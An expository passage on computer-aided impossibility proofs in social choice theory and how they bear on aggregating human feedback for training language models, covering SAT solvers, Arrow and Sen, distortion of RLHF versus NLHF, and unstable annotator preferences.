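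The solver can start by setting AB(P) to true. Since BC(P) is also true, the first clause makes CA(P) false, so the first annotator gets A above C against the second annotator's wishes. As in the proof of Arrow's theorem, the first annotator then decides every disputed pair, which violates the last clause. If the solver sets AB(P) to false instead, the second annotator becomes a dictator in the same way. No assignment satisfies every clause, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

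Tang and Lin (2009), in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*, checked this case in two ways, each in less than a second. They used a SAT solver, and they also searched for all rules that satisfy unanimity and independence, finding only the two dictatorships.

An "unsatisfiable" answer proves that no rule meets the conditions for this exact number of annotators and responses, if the encoding and the solver are correct. If the answer is "satisfiable", the assignment describes a rule that meets them. Some solvers also produce a record of their inference steps that a separate program can check.

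A solver's proof can be hard to follow, but other software can find a minimal unsatisfiable set, which is a group of contradictory clauses that becomes satisfiable if any one is removed. In *Computer-aided Methods for Social Choice Theory*, Geist and Peters demonstrate this by proving that, with three voters and three alternatives, no rule that picks a single winner is strategyproof and always elects an alternative if most voters rank it first. Their formula has 12,048 clauses, but nine of them, covering five profiles, are enough for a contradiction, and Geist and Peters turn those nine into a proof of a few paragraphs.

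### From two annotators to any number

The same encoding for ten annotators would need about 181 million variables. Tang and Lin avoid this by proving that if a rule met Arrow's conditions in a larger case, we could turn it into a rule that meets them in a smaller one.

To remove a response, we put it last in everyone's ranking, apply the original rule and delete the response from the result. The new rule inherits unanimity and independence, but it might have a dictator. Suppose removing B makes the first annotator a dictator over the remaining responses. The original rule had no dictator, so it contradicts the first annotator on some pair. We restore B and remove a response outside that pair. The resulting rule still contradicts the first annotator on that pair, so the first annotator isn't its dictator. Nobody else can be either, because with at least four responses, some pair contains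 neither removed response, and the first annotator already decides that pair.

To remove an annotator, we make two annotators always submit the same ranking. Tang and Lin show that with three or more annotators, we can choose the two so that no dictator appears. If a rule met Arrow's conditions for ten annotators and 100 responses, we could therefore reduce it step by step to one that met them for two annotators and three responses. The solver has ruled out any such rule.

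This reduction matters because general methods have struggled. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) reports that attempts to generate a proof of Arrow's theorem with a first-order theorem prover failed except in minimal cases. Such a prover works with general statements instead of a finite list. Chatterjee and Sen (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory*, are less impressed by new proofs of old theorems and find some of the existing induction proofs more insightful.

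The computer is more useful for varying the axioms. When Tang and Lin dropped unanimity, only 94 of the 10^28 rules satisfied independence. These are the degenerate rules on Mossel's list. Two copy an annotator's ranking, two reverse one, and 90 always put a particular response first or last. Tang and Lin concluded that independence, more than its conflict with unanimity, causes the impossibility. They then generalised the pattern into a theorem that implies both Arrow's theorem and Wilson's.

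### Searching a million combinations

If testing one set of axioms takes a second, we can test many sets and map which combinations are possible. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (Geist and Endriss, 2014) does this for the related problem of extending a ranking of individual objects to sets of objects. This problem arises in voting when a rule returns several tied winners. For example, an annotator who ranks A over B over C may have to compare a tie between A and C with a certain win for B.

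Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved in 1984 that, with six or more objects, no ranking of sets of those objects satisfies both dominance and independence. Dominance requires that adding an object better than everything in a set improves the set, and that adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse. Independence, which is unrelated to Arrow's condition, requires that if one set is better than another, adding the same new object to both doesn't reverse their order. Checking the six-object case directly would mean going through about 10^97 rankings, but a SAT solver needed about five seconds.

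Geist and Endriss took 20 axioms from the literature and tested every combination, about a million in all, for up to eight objects. They saved time by inferring some results from others, since adding axioms to an impossible set can't make it possible. The search took about a day and found 312,432 impossible combinations, roughly 30% of the total, all of which follow from 84 minimal theorems. Economists had earlier published the axioms in one of these theorems as consistent.

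They also proved that, for axioms of a certain logical form, an impossibility for a given number of objects extends to every larger number, so they didn't need a separate induction argument for each theorem. But the search can miss an impossibility that first appears with nine or more objects.

Solvers can also find the exact number of voters at which an impossibility begins. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner must sometimes give a voter a reason to abstain, but his proof needed 25 voters. Geist and Peters report that, for four alternatives, a solver found such a rule without this flaw for up to 11 voters and showed that none exists for 12.

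### Lotteries and real numbers

A rule that returns lotteries has infinitely many possible outputs, so true-or-false variables are not enough. In *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016) used an SMT solver, which also handles inequalities between real numbers, such as a requirement that alternative A's probability be at least 0.4.

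When there are at least four annotators and four responses, and annotators may rank responses as tied, no lottery rule can treat all annotators alike and all responses alike while also being efficient and strategyproof. Efficiency here means that no other lottery is at least as good for everyone and better for someone under all utilities that fit their rankings. Strategyproofness here is weaker than in Gibbard's theorem, because it excludes only lies that would pay off under all such utilities.

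Random dictatorship doesn't contradict this result, because an annotator whose favourites tie doesn't determine a single response. The usual extension draws further annotators to choose among the tied favourites, and the resulting lottery can be inefficient. The researchers started from a profile where that lottery is inefficient. Searching all roughly one million profiles was too slow, so they used about 10,000 reachable from that profile through a few small misreports. Proving impossibility on this subset is enough, because a rule that works on all profiles would also work on the subset. Manuel Eberl then checked the proof with Isabelle, a program for verifying mathematics.

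### Replacing yes or no with a grade

With graded axioms, the developer keeps some clauses compulsory and uses an optimisation solver to minimise the number of other clauses that fail, instead of asking whether all the clauses can hold.

The two-annotator case shows why every axiom needs a grade or a floor. Suppose we require unanimity, transitivity and non-dictatorship, and minimise the violations of independence. For each pair and each way the annotators can disagree about it, independence requires the rule to order the pair the same way in nine profiles. If the rule orders the pair differently in one of the nine, it violates eight clauses, and no other departure violates fewer. Arrow's theorem guarantees at least one departure, so the minimum is eight of the 864 clauses. One rule that achieves this minimum copies the first annotator on every profile but one. When the first annotator ranks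 A, B, C and the second ranks B, A, C, it returns B, A, C. This rule has no dictator in Arrow's sense, but the second annotator wins only one of the 54 disputes over pairs.

A developer who wants annotators to share power therefore also needs to set a minimum number of disputes that each annotator wins. If the minimum is zero, a dictatorship satisfies every independence clause, but if it is one, at least eight clauses fail. Raising the minimum towards 27, an equal division, and solving again each time would trace the rest of the frontier.

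Neither Tang and Lin nor Geist and Peters compute such a frontier for Arrow's axioms, and the inventors of σ_IIA and σ_U leave theirs to future work. Mennle and Seuken used linear programs to compute the nearest example, a frontier for lotteries, but it measures manipulability instead of independence. A frontier for a small case may not hold for larger ones. For instance, the lowest safe quota rises with the number of responses, so an induction step would have to account for how the grades change.

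### One feasible set for several objectives

Optimisation is easier if we choose a policy for one known population instead of a rule for every profile. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that each prompt offers two responses and that every annotator's utility is a weighted sum of the responses' features. For prompt z, let α_z be the list of differences between the two responses' features, and let p_z be the probability that the model picks the first. The model's impact is

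ψ = average over prompts of α_z × (p_z − 1/2).

The impact ψ measures how much of each feature the model delivers compared with tossing a coin. The vector θ_n lists annotator n's weights on the features. That annotator's welfare is the weighted sum θ_n · ψ, so it changes in proportion to the impact.

The feasible set contains every impact we could get by choosing each p_z freely between 0 and 1. It is convex, has flat sides and is symmetrical around zero. A model with only a few weights can't choose each probability freely, because its weights apply to all prompts at once. But Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can produce every impact inside the set, each with only one choice of weights (ignoring weights that no prompt tests). The model can get as close to the edge as we like if its weights can grow without limit. A developer can therefore pick the best point in the set and then work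 out the model.

Suppose the two responses differ by one unit of detail on half the prompts, and by one unit of accuracy on the other half. The feasible set is then a square, with each feature's impact between −1/4 and 1/4. All ten annotators value a unit of accuracy at 2. Seven of them value a unit of detail at 4, and the other three value it at −8. Under every objective in the table, the model always picks the more accurate response, so the objectives differ only in how often it picks the more detailed one.

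| Objective | Picks the detailed response | Welfare of each of the seven | Welfare of each of the three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average welfare (utilitarian) | 100% | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.6 |
| Random dictatorship (strategyproof) | 70% | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.54 |
| Highest average with nobody below zero (harm-bounded) | 62.5% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.525 |
| Best result for the worst-off | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

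One can trace the frontier between the three annotators' welfare and the average by setting a minimum for the three and raising it step by step. Each extra unit for them takes half a unit from each of the seven and lowers the average by 0.05. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that each equal increase in such a minimum lowers the average by at least as much as the one before. With several kinds of disputed prompt, the best policy first makes the concessions that lower the average least for each unit the three gain, so the frontier gets steeper.

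Annotators can manipulate the utilitarian policy by exaggerating. If the three annotators claim that detail is worth −10 to them, the average reported value of detail becomes negative and the model always picks the brief response, which raises their welfare from −1.5 to 2.5. The harm-bounded policy has the same weakness. Random dictatorship avoids it by using only which response each annotator prefers. A majority vote on each prompt also avoids it, and in this example gives the same result as the utilitarian policy. Such votes are strategyproof here because utilities are weighted sums of features, whereas Gibbard's theorem allows any utilities.

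The framework also shows where standard training lies in the set. Suppose annotators always choose the response they prefer, each is equally likely to label any prompt, and the training prompts match those in use. Then a Bradley–Terry fit whose choice probabilities are used as the policy has the same impact as random dictatorship. If annotators' choices are noisy, the method is no longer strategyproof, because an annotator gains by choosing more consistently than their true preferences imply.

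Wojtowicz and colleagues computed these policies for human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. Among the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data, the utilitarian policy, standard training and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than a coin toss would. A welfare floor prevented this, and the welfare lost by imposing it was mostly due to a few people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's. Random dictatorship can lose almost all of the attainable welfare when a few people care greatly about something that most people mildly oppose, but its losses were limited in all four datasets.

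The numbers depend on comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which the researchers estimated from how consistently each person chose. Someone who answers carefully may therefore seem to care more than someone who answers carelessly. The method also needs features that capture what people care about, and a good estimate of which prompts the model will receive.

The feasible set describes one population, so it can't be used to grade Arrow's independence condition, which compares what a rule does on different profiles. Strategyproofness also compares profiles, and the results on it come from separate theorems about how the chosen point moves when reports change.

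### Training a rule on its violations

A neural network can act as a rule that takes any profile and returns a result, and a developer can train it to violate the axioms less. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024) take this approach, which belongs to a field that An and Du call neural social choice. The loss is the sum of how far the network's result violates each axiom, and training adjusts the network to lower it. For independence, the loss has to compare the network's results on two profiles in which the annotators order a pair the same way.

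A rule can have a low average loss even if it ignores the annotators. The rule that always returns A, B, C fails only unanimity, and on random profiles of ten annotators it fails only about 0.3% of the time, when all ten prefer B to A, C to B or C to A. Training on the average violation could therefore favour a network that returns a fixed ranking over one that imitates the Borda rule, which often violates independence. Testing unanimity only on profiles with a unanimous preference would make the failure visible, because the fixed ranking fails on about half of them.

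A network may violate a property even if random tests find no violations. If it passes 10,000 random tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.03% of profiles, but with ten annotators and three responses, that could be about 18,000 profiles. Random tests are especially weak evidence of strategyproofness, since a dishonest annotator would look for the profiles where lying helps.

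Proving that a network satisfies an axiom requires either checking every case or building the axiom into the network. An and Du describe tools that can certify some trained auction networks, only in restricted settings, and designs that guarantee honesty but allow fewer kinds of auction. With three responses and ten annotators, a computer could run the network on all 60 million profiles, but with 20 annotators there are 3.7 quadrillion, which is too many to check.

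Building one axiom into a network can make the others easier to check. If the network receives only the number of annotators who hold each ranking, it can't treat annotators differently, whatever its weights. With twenty annotators and three responses, there are then only 53,130 possible inputs, few enough to check them all for unanimity and independence. With four responses, there are about 960 billion.

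## Does a high score on these axioms make a training signal fair?

Researchers disagree about what developers could achieve if they were able to compute the whole frontier and train a model at any point on it. Some argue that no aggregate of human feedback can respect everybody, however well it scores on the axioms. Others doubt that the axioms describe fairness at all, or that annotators' answers are sound enough to combine.

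### Sen's theorem and universal alignment

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argues that no democratic process can align a model with everyone through human feedback. He bases this on Arrow's theorem and on Amartya Sen's 1970 theorem about individual rights.

Sen gives some people a protected pair, meaning two alternatives that differ only in something private to that person, such as the colour of their own walls. If the person prefers one of the two, the rule must not choose the other. Sen proved that no rule that works for every possible set of individual preferences can protect a pair for each of two people and also never choose an alternative when everyone prefers another. His theorem doesn't require independence or transitivity, so a developer can't avoid it by relaxing either.

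The conflict can arise in the earlier profile, where six annotators rank C, A, B and four rank A, B, C. Everyone prefers A to B, which excludes B. If one of the six has the right to decide between A and C, their preference for C excludes A. If one of the four also has the right to decide between B and C, their preference for B excludes C, and no response is left.

Mishra's example doesn't produce this conflict. Two annotators rank three statements about whether a political party is fascist, one as 3, 1, 2 and the other as 2, 3, 1. Choosing statement 2 respects both protected preferences and every preference the annotators share. Changing the second ranking to 1, 2, 3 would produce the conflict, and the error in the example doesn't affect the theorem.

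Mishra draws stronger conclusions than the theorems support. He infers from Sen's theorem that any model trained on human feedback will be misaligned with every user in some respect, but Sen showed only that each rule fails on at least one profile. If all ten annotators have the same ranking, for example, their shared favourite satisfies everybody. Mishra also infers from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule treats annotators equally. Many rules do, including Borda, though each violates some other condition. It is still true in practice that two developers with identical preference data can train different models because they aggregate the data differently. Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rules, which seems sensible whether or not one accepts the rest of his argument.

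Both theorems also assume one outcome for everybody, whereas a language model can answer different people differently. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which half the users value one response at 1 and another at 0, and the other half have the opposite values. Any lottery over the two responses that all users share gives them an average value of 1/2, but a model that can tell the two types of user apart can give everyone 1. If people care only about the responses they receive, personalisation can therefore satisfy both of Sen's conditions. The conflict returns when people also care what the model tells others, as many do about harmful content. Mishra himself recommends aligning models narrowly with particular groups of users.

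Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue more directly against universal alignment in *Mission Impossible*. In their model, each cultural group finds an action either acceptable or unacceptable in a given context, and a universally aligned policy takes only actions that every group accepts. They claim that no such policy exists once two groups disagree about some action. This doesn't follow, because both groups may accept some other action. The conclusion does follow from their stronger assumption that each group accepts exactly one action and no two groups accept the same one.

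They also give a graded version. Each group scores actions from 0 to 1 and is satisfied if the policy's average score reaches a threshold τ. Suppose there are N groups, and each scores its own favourite at 1 and everything else at ε, which is below τ. A policy that divides its probability evenly between the favourites gives each group an average of

ε + (1 − ε)/N.

This falls below τ when N > (1 − ε)/(τ − ε). With ε = 0.2 and τ = 0.5, an even split satisfies two groups but not three. No other split satisfies all three either, because raising one group's average lowers another's. But an action that every group scores at 0.6 would satisfy any number of groups, so the result holds only when no acceptable compromise exists.

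In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), who introduced σ_IIA and σ_U, reply to Mishra that he describes the limits on what anyone can achieve perfectly, while their measures help people do as well as possible within those limits. This is a good answer to the argument from Arrow's theorem but only a partial answer to the argument from Sen's, since neither measure records whether a rule respects anyone's rights. One could also grade respect for rights. In the profile above, choosing A or C overrides one person's protected preference, while choosing B contradicts all ten annotators, and a developer might reasonably treat those failures differently.

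### Stability and majority support are not fairness

Sana and colleagues avoid the term "fairness axioms" for independence and unanimity, although many writers use it. They think that stability and agreement with majorities may be useful when several AI agents have to cooperate, but that in political representation both can conflict with responsiveness (outcomes should change when preferences change) and proportionality (sizeable minorities should get some representation).

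The same profile of six and four annotators shows the conflict with proportionality. The Kemeny rule ranks the responses C, A, B. This ranking agrees with every majority, and removing a response doesn't change the order of the others, so the rule scores 1 on both σ_IIA and σ_U. But a model that always returns the top response gives four of the ten annotators their last choice every time.

Which rule looks best depends on what we measure. Suppose the six annotators value C at 1, A at 0.9 and B at 0, and the four value A at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0. The table compares three policies for this profile. We grade proportionality as Kim and colleagues do, by the smallest ratio of a response's probability to its share of first places.

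| Policy | σ_IIA and σ_U of the ranking | Probability of the Condorcet winner | Proportionality | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A (Borda) | 2/3 and 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Always C (Kemeny, maximal lottery) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| A 40%, C 60% (random dictatorship) | No ranking | 0.6 | 1 | 0.74 |

Borda gives the highest average utility here but scores lowest on Sana and colleagues' measures, even though it did best of the five rules they tested on Scottish elections. Random dictatorship is the only policy of the three that represents both camps. By reporting only one or two of these columns, a developer favours one of the policies.

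The last column also depends on information that rankings leave out. If the six annotators valued A at 0.1 instead of 0.9, their rankings and the first three columns would stay the same. But always returning A would give an average utility of 0.46, and always returning C would now be better.

### How much utility can comparisons lose?

Social choice theorists measure this loss by distortion, the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy that a method selects. A distortion of 1 is ideal, and a method's overall distortion is its worst case. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply the idea to training on human comparisons. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model, so that a person with utilities u picks x over y with probability

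σ(β(u(x) − u(y))),

where σ is the logistic function. The parameter β is the same for everyone. The larger it is, the more reliably people choose the response they like more.

If each person makes one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

for every number of responses, even with unlimited data. They illustrate the bound with a person who picks their least valued response over their most valued one 1% of the time. In that case β is about 4.6 and D(β) is about 2.34, so the best guarantee is about 43% of the achievable utility.

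To see why some loss is unavoidable, suppose 2.3% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. With β at 4.6, the small group picks A over any other response 99% of the time, and the large group picks the other response just over 51% of the time. Overall, every pair splits evenly, so the developer can't tell which response is A, even though its average utility is about 2.34 times that of any other. If people make several comparisons each, a method could in principle find A by looking at how each person's answers fit together. But the bound still applies to any method that gives at most 1/m of the probability to a response that loses to all the others, where m is the number of responses. Both RLHF and Nash learning (NLHF) satisfy that condition.

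| Method | Any policy allowed | Policy must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Above D(β), approaching at least β as β grows; at most D(β)² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit if the developer draws the two responses in each pair together |
| NLHF | D(β) | D(β) |

With β at 4.6, the upper limit for RLHF in the middle column is about 5.5. The last column is closer to practice because RLHF usually penalizes moving away from the original model.

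RLHF's exponential loss can arise with three responses, A, B and C. Suppose C appears in nearly all the comparisons, but the original model hardly ever returns it, so the trained policy is mostly limited to A and B. Most people like C best and value A slightly, while a tiny minority values only B. The fitted rewards for A and B depend almost entirely on how often people prefer each one to C. The minority picks B over C so reliably that B can get a higher reward than A, even though A's average utility is far higher.

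NLHF avoids this because its equilibrium policy does at least as well in comparisons as any rival that stays equally close to the original model, including the rival with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that if x does at least as well as y in comparisons, then x's average utility is at least 1/D(β) times y's, and the same argument applies to policies.

These results favour NLHF over Borda-like training, but they depend on the assumption that a utility of 1 means the same thing for everyone. Gölz and colleagues also call high average utility necessary but not sufficient for aligning a model with a diverse population. A policy can have low distortion and still leave a minority with nothing.

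Brodkey and colleagues address part of this problem by training a model that takes users' groups into account. With enough data, its distortion is at most D(β) within every group the developer specifies, even if the groups overlap. Each group's distortion is measured against the best single lottery for that group. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The highest distortion in any group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. The method can't improve on D(β) in the worst case if group membership reveals nothing about preferences, and the developer still has to decide which groups to protect.

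### Are the answers preferences?

All these measures treat the annotators' answers as their preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many answers don't reflect a stable preference. Psychologists and survey researchers have found for decades that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

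Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where the same person had judged nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, people scored language models' responses, and in PluriHarms they rated prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, as they did in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and response were identical both times. The researchers judged that 25 of these inconsistencies reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference formed on the spot. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Because all 44 cases were inconsistent, these proportions don't describe annotations in general. In PluriHarms, 17% of the ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points.

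The inconsistencies didn't average out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in ratings may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or downweighting inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

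A few unstable answers can change the grades considerably. In the running example, suppose two of the three annotators who rank C, A, B have no real preference between A and C and would answer A, C, B on another day. Six annotators would then prefer A to C, and the cycle would disappear. Borda returns A, B, C in both cases, but its σ_IIA and σ_U rise from 2/3 to 1. A developer who compares two rules by small differences in these scores should therefore ask some annotators the same question twice.

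Forced choices can also make people seem to disagree more than they do. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge responses to 107 prompts on topics where cultural, religious or regional background might matter. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or not and briefly explained why. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of the three participants. For example, people asked when Malaysia became independent might accept both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

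Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses independently at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two majority-supported responses, close to the 79% observed. The 79% figure therefore doesn't show that different cultural perspectives lie behind the judgements, although the written explanations support that interpretation for some prompts. With only 20 participants, the study is also too small to show how common such prompts are.

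Still, the design records whether an annotator could accept the response they rank lower, which rankings omit. If the six annotators who prefer C to A in the running example would all accept A, overruling them does little harm. σ_U treats that case the same as one where all six find A unacceptable.

### Who should decide, and about what?

High scores among annotators don't guarantee high scores among the people who use the model. If the three camps in the running example made up 20%, 40% and 40% of users instead of 40%, 30% and 30%, Borda would put C first and A last, reversing the ten annotators' result. Conitzer and colleagues therefore want developers to start by identifying everyone the system will affect. If developers can't ask everyone, they could draw a representative sample, using the methods that select citizens' assemblies. They could also let people elect representatives or delegate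 their say to somebody they trust. Small children and animals would need others to speak for them. In practice, developers have mostly recruited annotators through crowdwork platforms and contractors.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that preferences are the right input, even if they are perfectly representative. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some values have no common scale, so a person may be unable to give the complete ranking that Arrow's framework requires. Annotators also often answer a narrower question than developers assume, such as which of two responses is less harmful rather than which is better overall.

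Tan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards. Different systems could then follow different standards, and people could agree on a standard for different reasons. Negotiation may reduce disagreement, but the developer still needs a rule to settle what remains, with the same risk of vetoes and cycles.

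*Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) offers a way to represent disagreements about standards. It defines a decision as a profile, a rule and the outcome the rule returns, and an axiom as any condition that some decisions meet and others don't. People can therefore express preferences about how a decision is made as well as about its outcome. For example, they can require the rule to respect unanimity on every profile, or require only that the outcome respect unanimity on the current profile. On the running profile, a rule that always returns A, B, C meets the second requirement but not the first.

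Abramowitz and Mattei show that following an axiom when making decisions doesn't always produce decisions that satisfy it. Suppose there are two profiles and two outcomes, X and Y. People accept only X on the first profile, and only from a rule that always returns X, while on the second they accept only Y, and only from a rule that always returns Y. A rule that returns X on the first profile and Y on the second doesn't always return the same outcome, so people reject both decisions. This problem can't arise if an axiom restricts only the rule, or only the outcomes allowed on each profile, but it can if the axiom restricts both.

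Their framework lets a developer collect people's views about fairness instead of assuming they want independence and unanimity, but the developer still has to aggregate those views. Suppose the ten annotators rank average utility, majority support and proportionality as standards for choosing a policy. If their rankings split four, three and three in the same cyclic pattern as in the running example, every standard loses to another by majority vote.
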